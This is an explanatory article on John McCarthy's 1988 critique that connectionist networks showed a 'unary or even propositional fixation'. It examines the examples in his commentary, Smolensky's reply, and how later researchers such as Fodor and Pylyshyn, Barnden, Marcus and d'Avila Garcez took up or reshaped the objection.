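# McCarthy's 1988 "propositional fixation" critique of neural networks and whether it applies to deep learning

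## Propositions, relations and quantifiers, and the neural networks of the 1980s

In a one-page commentary published in 1988, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and of its logical school, wrote that the neural networks he had seen suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation", meaning that they classified single objects by their features and could not take in relations between objects. He was criticising connectionism, the programme of explaining or building intelligence with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Researchers who combine such networks with logic later turned his remark into a much stronger claim, that neural networks cannot represent first-order logic at all. They were still citing it in that form in December 2025, although the networks had changed a great deal by then. Whether the objection applies to deep learning, the training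 of networks with many layers, depends on which version is meant.

### From a proposition to a quantified sentence

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The kitchen is warm". Propositional logic represents each whole statement with a single letter and combines the letters with "and", "or", "not" and "if". If P stands for "The kitchen is warm" and Q for "The pantry is warm", nothing in P or Q shows that both statements are about warmth, or that either is about a room.

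A predicate represents a property separately from the object that has it, so Warm(kitchen) and Warm(pantry) show the same property in two different rooms. Warm is a unary predicate because it applies to one object at a time. Closet and Bedroom are also unary predicates. In Closet(x) and Bedroom(x), x is a variable, a placeholder for any room.

But many important facts about a house involve more than one room. For example, the pantry adjoins the kitchen, and expressing this relation between two rooms takes a binary predicate, Adjoins(pantry, kitchen). We can't get this fact from a list of each room's separate properties, because two houses can have the same ten rooms and different floor plans.

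First-order logic adds the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). With them one can write "every closet adjoins a bedroom":

∀x (Closet(x) → ∃y (Bedroom(y) ∧ Adjoins(x, y)))

Read aloud, this is "for every x, if x is a closet, then there is a y such that y is a bedroom and x adjoins y". The order of the quantifiers matters, because putting "there is a y" at the front would require a single bedroom that adjoins every closet in the house.

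*Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023) gives a similar progression using smokers. It starts with two facts, that Alice smokes and that Alice and Bob are friends. It then adds a conditional linking Alice's smoking to Bob's. Finally, it gives a general rule that friends of smokers smoke, which applies to everyone, including people who have not been listed.

### Grounding, and where it stops

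When somebody has listed the rooms, the quantifiers can go again. Grounding is the replacement of a quantified statement by its separate instances, one for each object or combination of objects. Call the rooms of a ten-room house r1 to r10. "For every x" turns into ten conditionals joined by "and", of which this is the one for r1:

If r1 is a closet, then (r2 is a bedroom and r1 adjoins r2), or (r3 is a bedroom and r1 adjoins r3), or … or (r10 is a bedroom and r1 adjoins r10).

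This conditional has nine alternatives, because no room adjoins itself. The other nine conditionals have the same form, which makes 90 alternatives. They are all built from ten statements of the form "this room is a closet", ten of the form "this room is a bedroom" and 90 about adjoining (45 if one letter serves for both directions). A single letter can stand for each statement. The result is a formula of propositional logic that is true of exactly the same ten-room houses as the quantified sentence.

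A system confined to propositions can therefore handle a quantified sentence if the domain is finite and fixed. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) states that grounding turns any first-order problem over a finite domain into an equivalent propositional one. Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic or other symbolic systems, relies heavily on this conversion. According to *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025), nearly all neurosymbolic models define their logic through propositional representations.

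Grounding can produce very large formulas. *Grounding FO and FO(ID) with Bounds* (2014) states that the size of a naive grounding is polynomial in the number of objects and exponential in the width of the formula, which is roughly the number of variables in use at once. The closet sentence has two variables and needs 9,900 alternatives for a house of 100 rooms. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a three-variable rule that if x neighbours y, and y lies in z, then x lies in z. One of its test sets has 272 places, so fully grounding this rule yields about 20 million instances. Another has 14,505 entities, for which a three-variable rule would yield about three trillion.

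A worse difficulty arises when the number of rooms isn't fixed beforehand. If the house gains an eleventh room, the list needs an eleventh conditional, and each of the ten old conditionals needs a tenth alternative. Otherwise, a closet whose only neighbouring bedroom is the new room would satisfy the quantified sentence but violate its old conditional.

A longer list of propositions drawn up in advance does not help. Suppose the list mentions k rooms, and every closet among them adjoins a bedroom. Two larger houses can agree on everything about those k rooms and each have one further closet, which adjoins a bedroom in only one of the houses. Every proposition on the list then has the same truth value in both houses, but "every closet adjoins a bedroom" is true of one and false of the other. The argument works for any k. One could give the whole sentence its own letter, but nothing about r3's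 neighbours would follow from that letter and "r3 is a closet".

In practice, a bound is often enough. A list made for a hundred rooms, with extra letters for which rooms exist, would cover nearly every house. But a bound also changes which conclusions follow from the same premises. In Belle's example, somebody is a friend of Bob, Carol is not, and nobody is their own friend. If Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, Alice must be the friend, but in an infinite domain it could be someone other than Alice.

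### Variable binding

In the closet sentence, x occurs in both Closet(x) and Adjoins(x, y) and must stand for the same room in both. Variable binding temporarily ties a role or variable to whatever fills it, so that one rule can apply to any object. The repeated letter marks this binding on paper, but it is less obvious what could mark it in a network.

If a network represents a sentence by switching on one unit for Mary, one for John and one for loving, "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" produce the same pattern, and no later stage of the network can recover who loves whom. The same problem arises in vision. If a network has separate units for colours and shapes, a red apple and a green pear switch on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so do a green apple and a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses this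 example to illustrate what neuroscientists call the superposition catastrophe, and traces a simple form of the problem back to the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

The obvious repair is to build the role into the feature, with one unit for John as agent (the one who loves) and another for John as patient (the one who is loved). This distinguishes the two sentences about Mary and John. But Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known philosophical attack on connectionism, showed that it fails when a belief combines two relations. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active features are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has exactly the same features.

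Finer features would help, such as "agent of a loving of Mary" for John. But having a unit for every such combination amounts to grounding, and 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million units. Even then, Fodor and Pylyshyn noted, the scheme could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Network designers have since proposed several other ways of binding, which are discussed later with the hand-built networks.

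### A network of the 1980s

Each unit of a connectionist network holds a number, its activation, typically between 0 and 1. Connections run between units, and each has a weight, which is positive if activity in the sending unit excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. To find the activation of a unit u, the program multiplies the activation of each sending unit i by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function f:

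a(u) = f( Σ a(i) · w(i, u) ), summed over the sending units i

The simplest f is a step function. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the threshold is 0.65, so a sum of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a sum of 0.2 leaves it off. The article also describes a network that classifies animals. Each input unit stands for a characteristic ("has hooves", "swims", "has fangs") and each output unit for a kind of animal. With 100 units in each of the two layers, the network has 10,000 weights, which would be impractical to set by hand.

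Training sets the weights from examples. The program presents the features of a known animal, compares the output with the correct answer, and changes each weight by a small learning rate times the error of the output unit times the activation of the input unit. If "horse" should be 1 but is 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from each active feature to "horse" increases by 0.1, while the weights from inactive features stay the same. The program repeats this over many passes through the examples. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through the network so that training can also adjust "hidden" units between input and output.

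The method worked on problems that people cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text fairly well, and a 1986 network that learned the past tenses of 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training.

The input is the part of the animal network that matters for McCarthy's objection. It is a fixed list of 100 numbers, all about one animal. It has no place for a second animal, or for the fact that the second is chasing the first. A designer could add another 100 units for the second animal and a few more for the chase. But what the network has learned about hooves in the first block of units would not carry over to the second block, and a third animal would need a third block.

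Neural networks were linked to propositional logic long before the 1980s. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts described nets of idealised all-or-none neurons in propositional logic, and needed "more complicated logical means" only for nets containing circles.

### Later machines

A graph neural network takes as input a set of objects and the links between them, with a vector (a list of numbers) for each object. In each layer, the network aggregates the messages each object receives from its neighbours, for instance by adding them, and combines the result with the object's own vector. *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) describes the procedure in these two steps. The network uses the same weights for every object, so it can process a house with ten rooms or forty. If the links represent "adjoins", a closet's vector can encode after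 one layer that some neighbour is a bedroom.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2017, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each position in the sequence has a vector, which the network uses to compute a "query", a "key" and a "value" with separate learned weights. In the process called attention, the match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much of the second position's value goes into updating the first. In an ordinary network, as Greff and colleagues point out, the architecture and the trained weights largely fix the routes along which information travels. Attention computes the strength of each route again for every input. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, treats the transformer as a graph network that links every token to every other, with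 position codes added to mark word order.

Current language models are transformers trained to predict the next token of a text. The user supplies a prompt, which may contain instructions, facts or worked examples, and the model continues from there with its weights unchanged. Adapting to a task through examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning without training* that the mechanism is still largely unknown, and they offer a partial account. They show that, in a transformer block, processing an input with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context after a small change to some of the weights, though the stored weights stay the same.

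Chain of thought also works through the text. The model writes intermediate steps and then reads them before it answers. For example, if asked about the closets in a house, it might list them and check each in turn. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says, roughly, that in-context learning changes the task, while chain of thought changes the computation.

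### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about McCarthy's remark often shift between claims that need different evidence. One claim is about expressiveness, meaning whether any setting of a network's weights can compute a given function. There has never been much doubt that networks in general can be expressive enough. They can mimic a computer's circuits, and Fodor and Pylyshyn, who objected to networks on other grounds, readily granted that one could implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Whether a particular architecture of a given size can compute the function is less obvious, but mathematicians can settle it by proof.

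Whether the right weights exist and whether training finds them are separate questions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A network without hidden units cannot compute it with any weights, but a network with a hidden layer can. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who publicised this limitation in 1969, also speculated that nobody would be able to train the larger network. Backpropagation later showed that it could be trained.

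A trained network might also be unreliable. It might judge almost every ten-room house correctly but make mistakes on houses with forty rooms or on rooms with unfamiliar names. A proof that good weights exist does not rule out such mistakes, and a high average score can hide them.

The last question is whether a system can use a fact just by being told it. This was close to McCarthy's reason for preferring logic. As Belle explains, people can inspect the knowledge in a logical system and improve the system's behaviour by making statements to it. If someone adds "the cupboard under the stairs is a closet" to a logical database, the rule about closets immediately applies to the cupboard. The animal network has no input for such a sentence, so its makers would have to collect examples and retrain it. A language model accepts the sentence in its prompt, but may not use it everywhere it is relevant.

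## What McCarthy wrote in 1988 and how Smolensky replied

McCarthy's remark comes from *Epistemological challenges for connectionism*, a commentary of about a page on Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Both appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long "target articles" like Smolensky's together with short commentaries and a reply by the author. Paul Smolensky worked at the University of Colorado and had helped to build the network that McCarthy chose as his main example.

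### The level below symbols

Smolensky wanted to state what connectionists were claiming, without judging whether they were right. In traditional cognitive science, a model of someone solving a physics problem manipulates symbols such as "voltage" and "resistance", which are also the concepts the person consciously uses. Smolensky accepted this picture for a beginner who follows memorised rules one at a time. He rejected it for perception, fluent speech and expert intuition, which he assigned to an "intuitive processor", a connectionist network. In this network, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so a single unit represents something finer than a concept. He called the level of units subsymbolic. He proposed that only a description at this level could be complete and precise, and that symbolic rules would describe intuition approximately,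 as Newtonian mechanics describes a quantum system.

One example in the article is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Many units each encode one legal combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance, and no unit contains Ohm's law itself. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always arrives at the answer that Ohm's law gives. If the information is inconsistent, it settles on a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible.

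Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear whether connectionist models have adequate computational power" for high-level cognitive tasks, and he thought a substantial empirical assessment was probably at least ten years away.

### The room network

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues had built a network that fills in the typical contents of a room. (PDP, for "parallel distributed processing", was another name for connectionism.) Psychologists use the term "schema" for a package of knowledge about, for example, a typical kitchen or birthday party. Rumelhart and his colleagues wanted to show that a network could do what a schema does without storing any such package.

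The network has 40 units, one for each of 40 descriptors such as "ceiling", "small", "oven", "bathtub" and "clothes-hanger". The researchers asked two people to imagine an office and to judge which descriptors were true of it. They did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and repeated the round until they had 16 descriptions of each type, or 80 in all. They admitted to adjusting the data slightly to bring out certain points. They did not train the network. They calculated the weight between any two units i and j from how often the two descriptors occurred together:

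w(i, j) = ln [ P(both) · P(neither) / ( P(only i) · P(only j) ) ]

Suppose 15 of the 80 rooms had both a stove and a refrigerator, 63 had neither, one had only a stove and one had only a refrigerator. The weight is ln(15 × 63), or about 6.9, which is strongly positive. Descriptors that occur independently get a weight of zero, and those that exclude each other, such as "very small" and "large", get a negative weight.

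The user switches on a few units and holds them on. The program then picks other units at random, one at a time, and adds up the weighted activity reaching each one. A positive sum pushes the unit's activation towards 1, and a negative sum pushes it towards 0. With "ceiling" and "oven" held on, the network adds a coffee cup, then a sink and a refrigerator, then "small", and ends with 15 descriptors on that together describe a typical kitchen.

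Forty on-or-off units have about a trillion possible states, but when the network starts from a single descriptor, it always settles into one of five, one for each type of room. It can also blend types. With both "bed" and "sofa" on, it produces a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace.

In the target article, Smolensky said this network had "variables and constants, default values" and other features of a schema. By a variable he meant an attribute that can take several values, like the size of the room, rather than a placeholder for any room, like the x in "for every x, if x is a closet, then x adjoins a bedroom".

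### McCarthy's argument

McCarthy thought the subsymbolic level "plausible enough to be worth exploring", but found it somewhat implausible that the connectionism of his day modelled it. His own work pursued the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols. He did not argue for that conjecture here. He limited his challenges to epistemology, by which he meant what a system finally learns, and left out heuristics, or how it learns. His objection therefore does not depend on the training method, since a better learning procedure will not help if the network cannot represent a fact.

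McCarthy was particularly concerned with "elaboration tolerance", which he defined as how well people can extend a representation to cover further phenomena. He wrote that, by this standard, the connectionist networks he knew of showed "the unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition".

A typical pattern recogniser of the 1950s described a figure by a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether its lines were straight, whether it was in one piece and whether it contained a loop. Such a list could not record that a rectangle contains a circle above a triangle.

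The room network has the same kind of input. Its descriptors are unary predicates, such as "contains a stove", and in any one run they all apply to the same room. A single letter can therefore replace "x contains a stove", which explains the words "or even propositional". For any choice of weights, a formula of propositional logic can answer any yes-or-no question that the network answers from 40 such letters, because "and", "or" and "not" are enough to express any truth table.

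The connections don't change this, because the weight between "stove" and "refrigerator" links two properties of one room, and nothing in the network links that room to another.

McCarthy gave two examples of what was missing. A butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and a small windowless room that adjoins only a bedroom is a closet. He did not explain why the room network must fail on these examples, but a simple case shows that it must. Two small windowless rooms with identical cupboards, one between a kitchen and a dining room and the other off a bedroom, give the network the same 40 inputs, so no choice of weights can make it label the first a butler's pantry and the second a closet.

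In practice, a room's contents often indicate its position. The descriptors include "clothes-hanger", so a network with data from enough houses might identify most closets by their hangers.

A designer could also add a 41st descriptor, "adjoins only a bedroom". This would be no stranger than "contains a stove", which already includes a relation, meaning that there is a y such that y is a stove and y is in x. Adding the descriptor would leave the 780 existing weights unchanged and require only 40 new ones, because the formula computes each weight from two descriptors alone. McCarthy's warning that the old network might have "no salvage value" is therefore too pessimistic for an extension of this kind.

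But someone would have to supply the new descriptor's value for each room, and they would need to know which of its neighbours is a bedroom. Identifying rooms was supposed to be the network's job. McCarthy's proposed test rules out this shortcut. He wrote that his concerns might be satisfied if someone explained the inputs and outputs of a network that could label every room of a house, even rooms recognisable only by their neighbours. He asked only for this specification, not for a working system.

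Another network in the 1986 chapter comes close to this for a different object, the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see as facing left or right. Each of the network's 16 units represents one reading of one corner, for example that it is the lower left corner of the front face. Units for neighbouring corners in the same view of the cube excite each other, and units for conflicting readings inhibit each other. When all the units start switched off, the network almost always ends with a consistent reading of all eight corners. The reading of each corner thus depends on the others. However, the designers built into the wiring which corners are neighbours, and the input can't change that. A network wired this way for one house might identify every room in it but be useless for a house with a different floor plan.

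To cover different floor plans, the input has to include which rooms adjoin. For a ten-room house, one could make ten copies of the room network and add 45 units, one for each pair of rooms that might adjoin. The old weights would still work inside each copy, but weights of the same kind wouldn't be enough to connect the copies. If room r1 looks like a kitchen, r2 should become more likely to be a pantry only if the two rooms adjoin, but a weight between a unit for r1 and a unit for r2 has the same effect whether or not they do. Each pair of rooms would need its own set of extra units that respond to the combination of what each room looks like and whether the two adjoin. McCarthy wrote that one "might have to build an entirely different connectionist network". That overstates the change, because the knowledge about single rooms would survive, but everything about relations between rooms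 would have to be new.

Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed a related problem. A living room often has more than one chair, but their network has a single fixed set of units for each type of object. They called this an "apparent deficiency" and suggested using several sets of units, each able to represent a different chair in a different role. This solution again relies on copying units, and the designer has to decide in advance how many chairs the network can represent.

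### The connecting rod

According to McCarthy, the vision projects at Stanford and MIT in the 1960s were partly an attempt to escape the unary bias of the 1950s, and their slogan was "description, not mere discrimination". To pick up a connecting rod (the part that joins an engine's piston to its crankshaft), a robot needs a description of the rod that includes its location and orientation, not just the information that the scene contains one.

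This is a weaker demand than the one about rooms. A few numbers specify the location and orientation of one rod, and a network could produce them with output units for coordinates and angles, without a mechanism for relations among objects. A heap of rods lying across one another would be harder. McCarthy thought that connectionist models could perhaps meet the demand, and that it was "very likely that it can be done subsymbolically". He hoped that Smolensky would address the question, but Smolensky did not mention the rod in his reply.

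### Q and X

McCarthy's last example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) fed it text through a window of seven letters. Each position in the window has 29 input units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units for features of the sound and its stress. The network computes the sound of the middle letter, then the text moves along by one. Counting thresholds, the network has 18,629 weights, which McCarthy rounded to 20,000. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it produced the right sound 95% of the time. On 439 further words from the same child, it was right 78% of the time.

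McCarthy compared this with an English speaker who is told that, when the People's Republic of China writes Chinese names in Roman letters, Q stands for the sound "ch" and X for "sh". The speaker can use this fact at once when reading an English text aloud. "Clearly this isn't accomplished by instantly adjusting thousands of synaptic connections", McCarthy wrote. He asked how connectionists would make systems like NETtalk elaboration tolerant in this way.

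In this case, NETtalk has the inputs and outputs it needs. It has units for Q and X at every position in the window, and its table of sounds includes those at the start of "chin" and "shin". Enough examples of Chinese names would presumably have taught it the new pronunciations, but it has no way of taking in the rule itself. It learned even the regular features of English spelling gradually, through practice. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that the soft "c" took longer to learn than the hard "c", which occurred about twice as often in the training words. An engineer couldn't simply rewrite the weights from X either, because X has to keep its usual sound in "taxi".

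The NETtalk example raises a different issue from the butler's pantry. A network might represent all the relations between the rooms of a house and still have no way of accepting an instruction. McCarthy treated both as failures of elaboration tolerance, but he called the question about NETtalk "semi-heuristic", presumably because it partly concerns how a system learns.

### What changed between the drafts, and what McCarthy never claimed

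Two drafts from the summer of 1987 show which parts of the commentary came late. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, already had the pantry, the closet, "no salvage value" and the connecting rod on 28 July. He used the phrase "elaboration tolerant" there without defining it. The test about a whole house was missing, and so was the paragraph on NETtalk, though his private notes below the text include the words "q in Chinese". By 13 August McCarthy had added the definition, the test and the NETtalk paragraph, and had changed "unary and even propositional" to "unary or even propositional". (The drafts also settle a small point about the text, because the machine-read version of the publisher's copy has "prepositional fixation".)

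In July, McCarthy mainly objected to unary inputs. With these additions, by August they had become one example of a wider concern about how much of a system can be kept when its task grows.

No version mentions quantifiers or first-order logic. The examples do go beyond unary predicates, and one of them even needs quantifiers. "Between" relates three rooms, and "adjoining only a bedroom" has an "every" hidden in it, as a formal definition of McCarthy's closet makes plain:

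Small(x) ∧ ¬HasWindow(x) ∧ ∃y (Bedroom(y) ∧ Adjoins(x, y) ∧ ∀z (Adjoins(x, z) → z = y))

In words, x is small and windowless, there is a bedroom y that adjoins x, and every room adjoining x is y. For a house with a fixed number of rooms, grounding would remove these quantifiers again. A network with inputs for ten rooms and for every adjoining pair could therefore be purely propositional and still distinguish a closet from a pantry. McCarthy's examples count against unary inputs, but they count against propositional inputs in general only if the number of rooms is not fixed, and he did not discuss that condition.

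He also gave no proof of impossibility. He wrote of "the connectionist examples I have seen", and he qualified his verdict on the room network with "as far as I can see". Other commentators in the same issue went much further, including Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, who called connectionist models restricted to associations among subsymbols "demonstrably inadequate". Smolensky objected that this conclusion was premature because it was drawn from a single model.

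### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky began his reply to McCarthy by conceding that the comments about unary fixation and the lack of elaboration tolerance "seem to be on target". He wrote that connectionists tended to give a model the bare minimum of representational power for its task, and that if the task grew even a little, "the model has to be scrapped". He saw this as a sign that connectionist representations were immature. Smolensky had helped design the room network, so his concession is strong evidence that McCarthy had described the existing models fairly. He conceded more than he needed to, since many of that network's weights would survive an extension.

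Smolensky denied that there was a limit in principle, writing that it would be a mistake to leave the impression that connectionist models "cannot represent relations higher than unary". One technique is to bind the arguments of a relation to its slots, such as the slots for the lover and the loved in "loves". Much of this work used units that each represent the conjunction of a feature of the slot and a feature of whatever fills it. The work he cited included Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 networks for semantic relations, a 1985 network by David Touretzky and Hinton that applied if-then rules, and Smolensky's own method for representing symbolic structures.

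All of these were older than McCarthy's commentary. They did not refute him, because he had attributed unary fixation only to the examples he had seen, not to connectionism as a whole. Citing them did not show that the method worked in general, either. The simplest conjunctive units, such as one for John as agent, lead to the confusion between two simultaneous relations that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

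For the rooms, Smolensky proposed training the network on patterns "describing configurations of rooms, with the necessary interrelations included". This is the right kind of change because it puts the missing information into the input, but it doesn't fully answer McCarthy's test. Smolensky did not explain how many rooms a pattern would cover, how it would represent the fact that two rooms adjoin, or what the outputs would be. The order of the rooms is also a problem, because the rooms of a ten-room house can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders, each of which gives the network a different pattern. As in the animal network, what the network learns at one position in the input won't carry over to another unless the designers make the positions share their weights.

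He answered the question about Chinese names more fully, using two systems. The intuitive processor holds the reader's knowledge of English pronunciation in connections like those of NETtalk, which all act in parallel. A separate "conscious rule interpreter", also a connectionist network, stores the rules for Q and X in verbal form and applies them one at a time. When the reader comes to a name that begins with Q, the intuitive processor settles slowly because the sequence of letters is so unlike English. The delay gives the slower rule interpreter time to apply its rule. With practice, the intuitive processor gradually adjusts its weights to the new names.

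Smolensky drew several predictions from this. At first, readers would be conscious of using the rules, and other conscious activities would interfere with their pronunciation. They would also make many more mistakes if the new rules concerned letters that are easy to pronounce in English, for instance if T and K stood for the sounds of D and G, because the intuitive processor would settle on the ordinary sound before the rule interpreter could apply the new rule. Psychologists could test these predictions on people without building a network, but confirming them would not show that a network can be instructed.

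Smolensky's account partly contradicts McCarthy's remark about synapses. He agreed that the connections for pronunciation change slowly, but wrote that storing the rule does require many connections in the rule interpreter to change at once. He proposed that a network that already understands a language has a "virtual" stable state for each well-formed sentence, and that hearing the sentence once turns this into a real stable state, which is a stored memory. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this could work.

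On this view, NETtalk doesn't need to accept instructions if another network accepts them for it. The other network must understand English well enough to remember a rule, recognise when it applies and carry it out. In the target article, Smolensky had said of such interpretation that "we are not actually able to do it now". He could explain where a rule about Q and X would go, but he had no network that could take the rule in English.

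## How the objection was taken up and changed between 1988 and 2025

McCarthy's one-page critique appeared in the same year as a much longer attack on connectionism by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. By 1990 their argument had reached working programmers through *Programming Paradigms*, a column in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Both objections concern how a network could represent that one thing is related to another, but they rest on different premises, and a network could meet either objection without meeting the other.

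### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody meets an English speaker who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise any phrase in it without learning the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the speaker's ability systematic, meaning that understanding some sentences goes together with understanding certain others. They explained it by saying that speakers build sentences out of reusable parts. Someone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" goes between two of them, can form both sentences.

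They argued that thoughts must have parts for the same reason, and they confidently expected this of most animals too. They thought it would be very strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the one with the triangle larger than the square.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that inference is also systematic. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer P from "P and Q". In the networks they had in mind, a separate node stands for each whole statement, so a designer can connect the node for "P and Q and R" to the node for P without doing the same for "P and Q". A designer could even build a network that simplifies statements with three or five parts but not those with two or four. So a designer can make a network systematic, but nothing about networks explains why every human mind is systematic.

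McCarthy's objection was different from Fodor and Pylyshyn's. They accepted that a node could stand for a relation, as in networks for the Necker cube. Suppose a network for ten-room houses has a unit for each ordered pair of rooms, such as "r1 is above r2". It can represent relations between rooms, which McCarthy found missing. Fodor and Pylyshyn would still object that the designer could have left out "r2 is above r1" without affecting anything else. Conversely, a system with only unary predicates can be fully systematic. If it can represent a warm kitchen and a small pantry, it can also represent a small kitchen and a warm pantry. But it can't distinguish a butler's pantry from a closet with the same contents.

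The two objections are most alike on the subject of size. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that adding tape to a Turing machine leaves the machine unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections. This resembles McCarthy's worry that engineers would have to rebuild the room network to cover a whole house. But Fodor and Pylyshyn did not rely on this argument, because it assumes that human thought has unlimited capacity, which connectionists denied.

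### Does it matter if a network only implements symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, it can't explain systematicity. If its designers give it structured representations, and operations that depend on the structure, it is a symbol system running on a network. Connectionism then explains how a brain might carry out symbolic thought, but it isn't a new theory of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no principled objection to such networks. They also suggested that connectionists could limit their claims to statistical inference, though they doubted that much of cognition consists of it.

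If connectionism became a theory of implementation, that was a defeat for psychologists who hoped to do without symbols, but it would have been a success for McCarthy's purposes. He wanted a network that could label the rooms of a house, and one that did so by implementing a logic program would qualify. The column in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* overlooked this difference when it told programmers that if connectionism cannot model the architecture of the mind, "then neural nets are far less powerful" than many of their proponents believed. That doesn't follow from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because a network that implements a symbol system can compute whatever the symbol system can.

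Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. One of their examples uses the slowness of neurons, which limits any mental process lasting less than a second to about 100 successive steps. A correct way to add two numbers is to take 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million in this way takes a million rounds, but most people can give the answer in under a second. Facts about neurons therefore rule out an algorithm that is logically flawless. (Neurons might manage more than 100 steps, but hardly a million.)

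Another example is generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also raises its estimate that gorillas do, because it stores the two animals as overlapping patterns. A symbolic program needs a rule to make this default assumption.

Chater and Oaksford also argued that structured representation could not be the real point of dispute, since connectionists had often tried to build it into networks. They cited several attempts, including the 1986 chapter on the room network, which McCarthy had used to show that the structure was missing. Their reply shows that implementation matters to psychology, but it is less effective against the argument from systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why minds are always systematic, and examples of structured networks show only that a network can be systematic.

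### Rules that hold for every instance

Quantifiers entered the debate soon after McCarthy's commentary, which did not mention them. In the early 1990s, Barnden imagined a network in *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes* that has learned from examples to output "atheist" for each communist in a certain town. The network may be right about every one of them, but none of its patterns of activity represents "all the communists in this town are atheists".

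This matters when another rule needs the general statement as its condition. In Barnden's example, a town whose communists are all atheists is eligible for a grant from the "Fundie Fund". A system can't apply this rule just by drawing conclusions about individual communists, because it also has to recognise that it has covered all of them.

Barnden considered a way around the problem. The system could represent an unspecified communist in the town, feed this description to the trained part of the network, and check whether it outputs "atheist". But networks of the time could not represent an unspecified person or use part of themselves as a subroutine. The method also fails if somebody merely says that all the communists are atheists, because the system should be able to record this as the speaker's belief without drawing conclusions from it about the town. Barnden concluded that networks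 need to represent the general statement explicitly, and he described this as a problem that connectionists might well solve.

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) focused more on whether a network learns a rule that holds for every instance. In his best-known example, the rule is that the output is the same as the input. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a binary number, and the training examples are all even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. People who see a few of these examples expect 1111 to produce 1111, but the network typically produces 1110.

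This happens because the learning rule leaves the weights from inactive units unchanged. The last input unit is always 0 during training, so the network learns nothing about it. The last output unit should also always be 0 during training, so it learns to stay off whatever the other digits are.

Suitable weights exist, since each input unit could switch on the corresponding output unit. The network fails to learn them, and McCarthy had deliberately left learning out of his challenge. The failure also depends on how the network encodes numbers. If a single input unit's activation is the number itself, a single connection with a weight of 1 computes the rule for every number.

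Marcus wrote that he opposed "only a particular subset" of connectionist models, those that have very little innate structure and learn by backpropagation. He complained that audiences took him to be against connectionism as a whole, however often he told them that his criticism did not apply to more sophisticated networks.

### From "unary" to a "theoretical limit"

Later researchers widened McCarthy's remark in a similar way. The change is easiest to follow in the work of Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City, University of London, who has spent more than twenty years combining logic with neural networks. His 2005 paper, *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, adapts McCarthy's title and identifies four problems that the commentary raised for connectionism. It describes one of them, elaboration tolerance, much as McCarthy did, but its versions of the other three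 differ from his.

He wrote that the propositional fixation was "based on the assumption that neural networks cannot represent relational knowledge", and called it "McCarthy's conjecture". But McCarthy had written about "the connectionist examples I have seen" and made no conjecture about networks in general. He also dropped the word "unary", which was the more accurate half of McCarthy's phrase.

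McCarthy's story about Q and X in Chinese names became the problem of using background knowledge in learning. d'Avila Garcez proposed solving it by translating rules into a network's initial design, before training. But the reader in McCarthy's story learns the rule after learning to read English.

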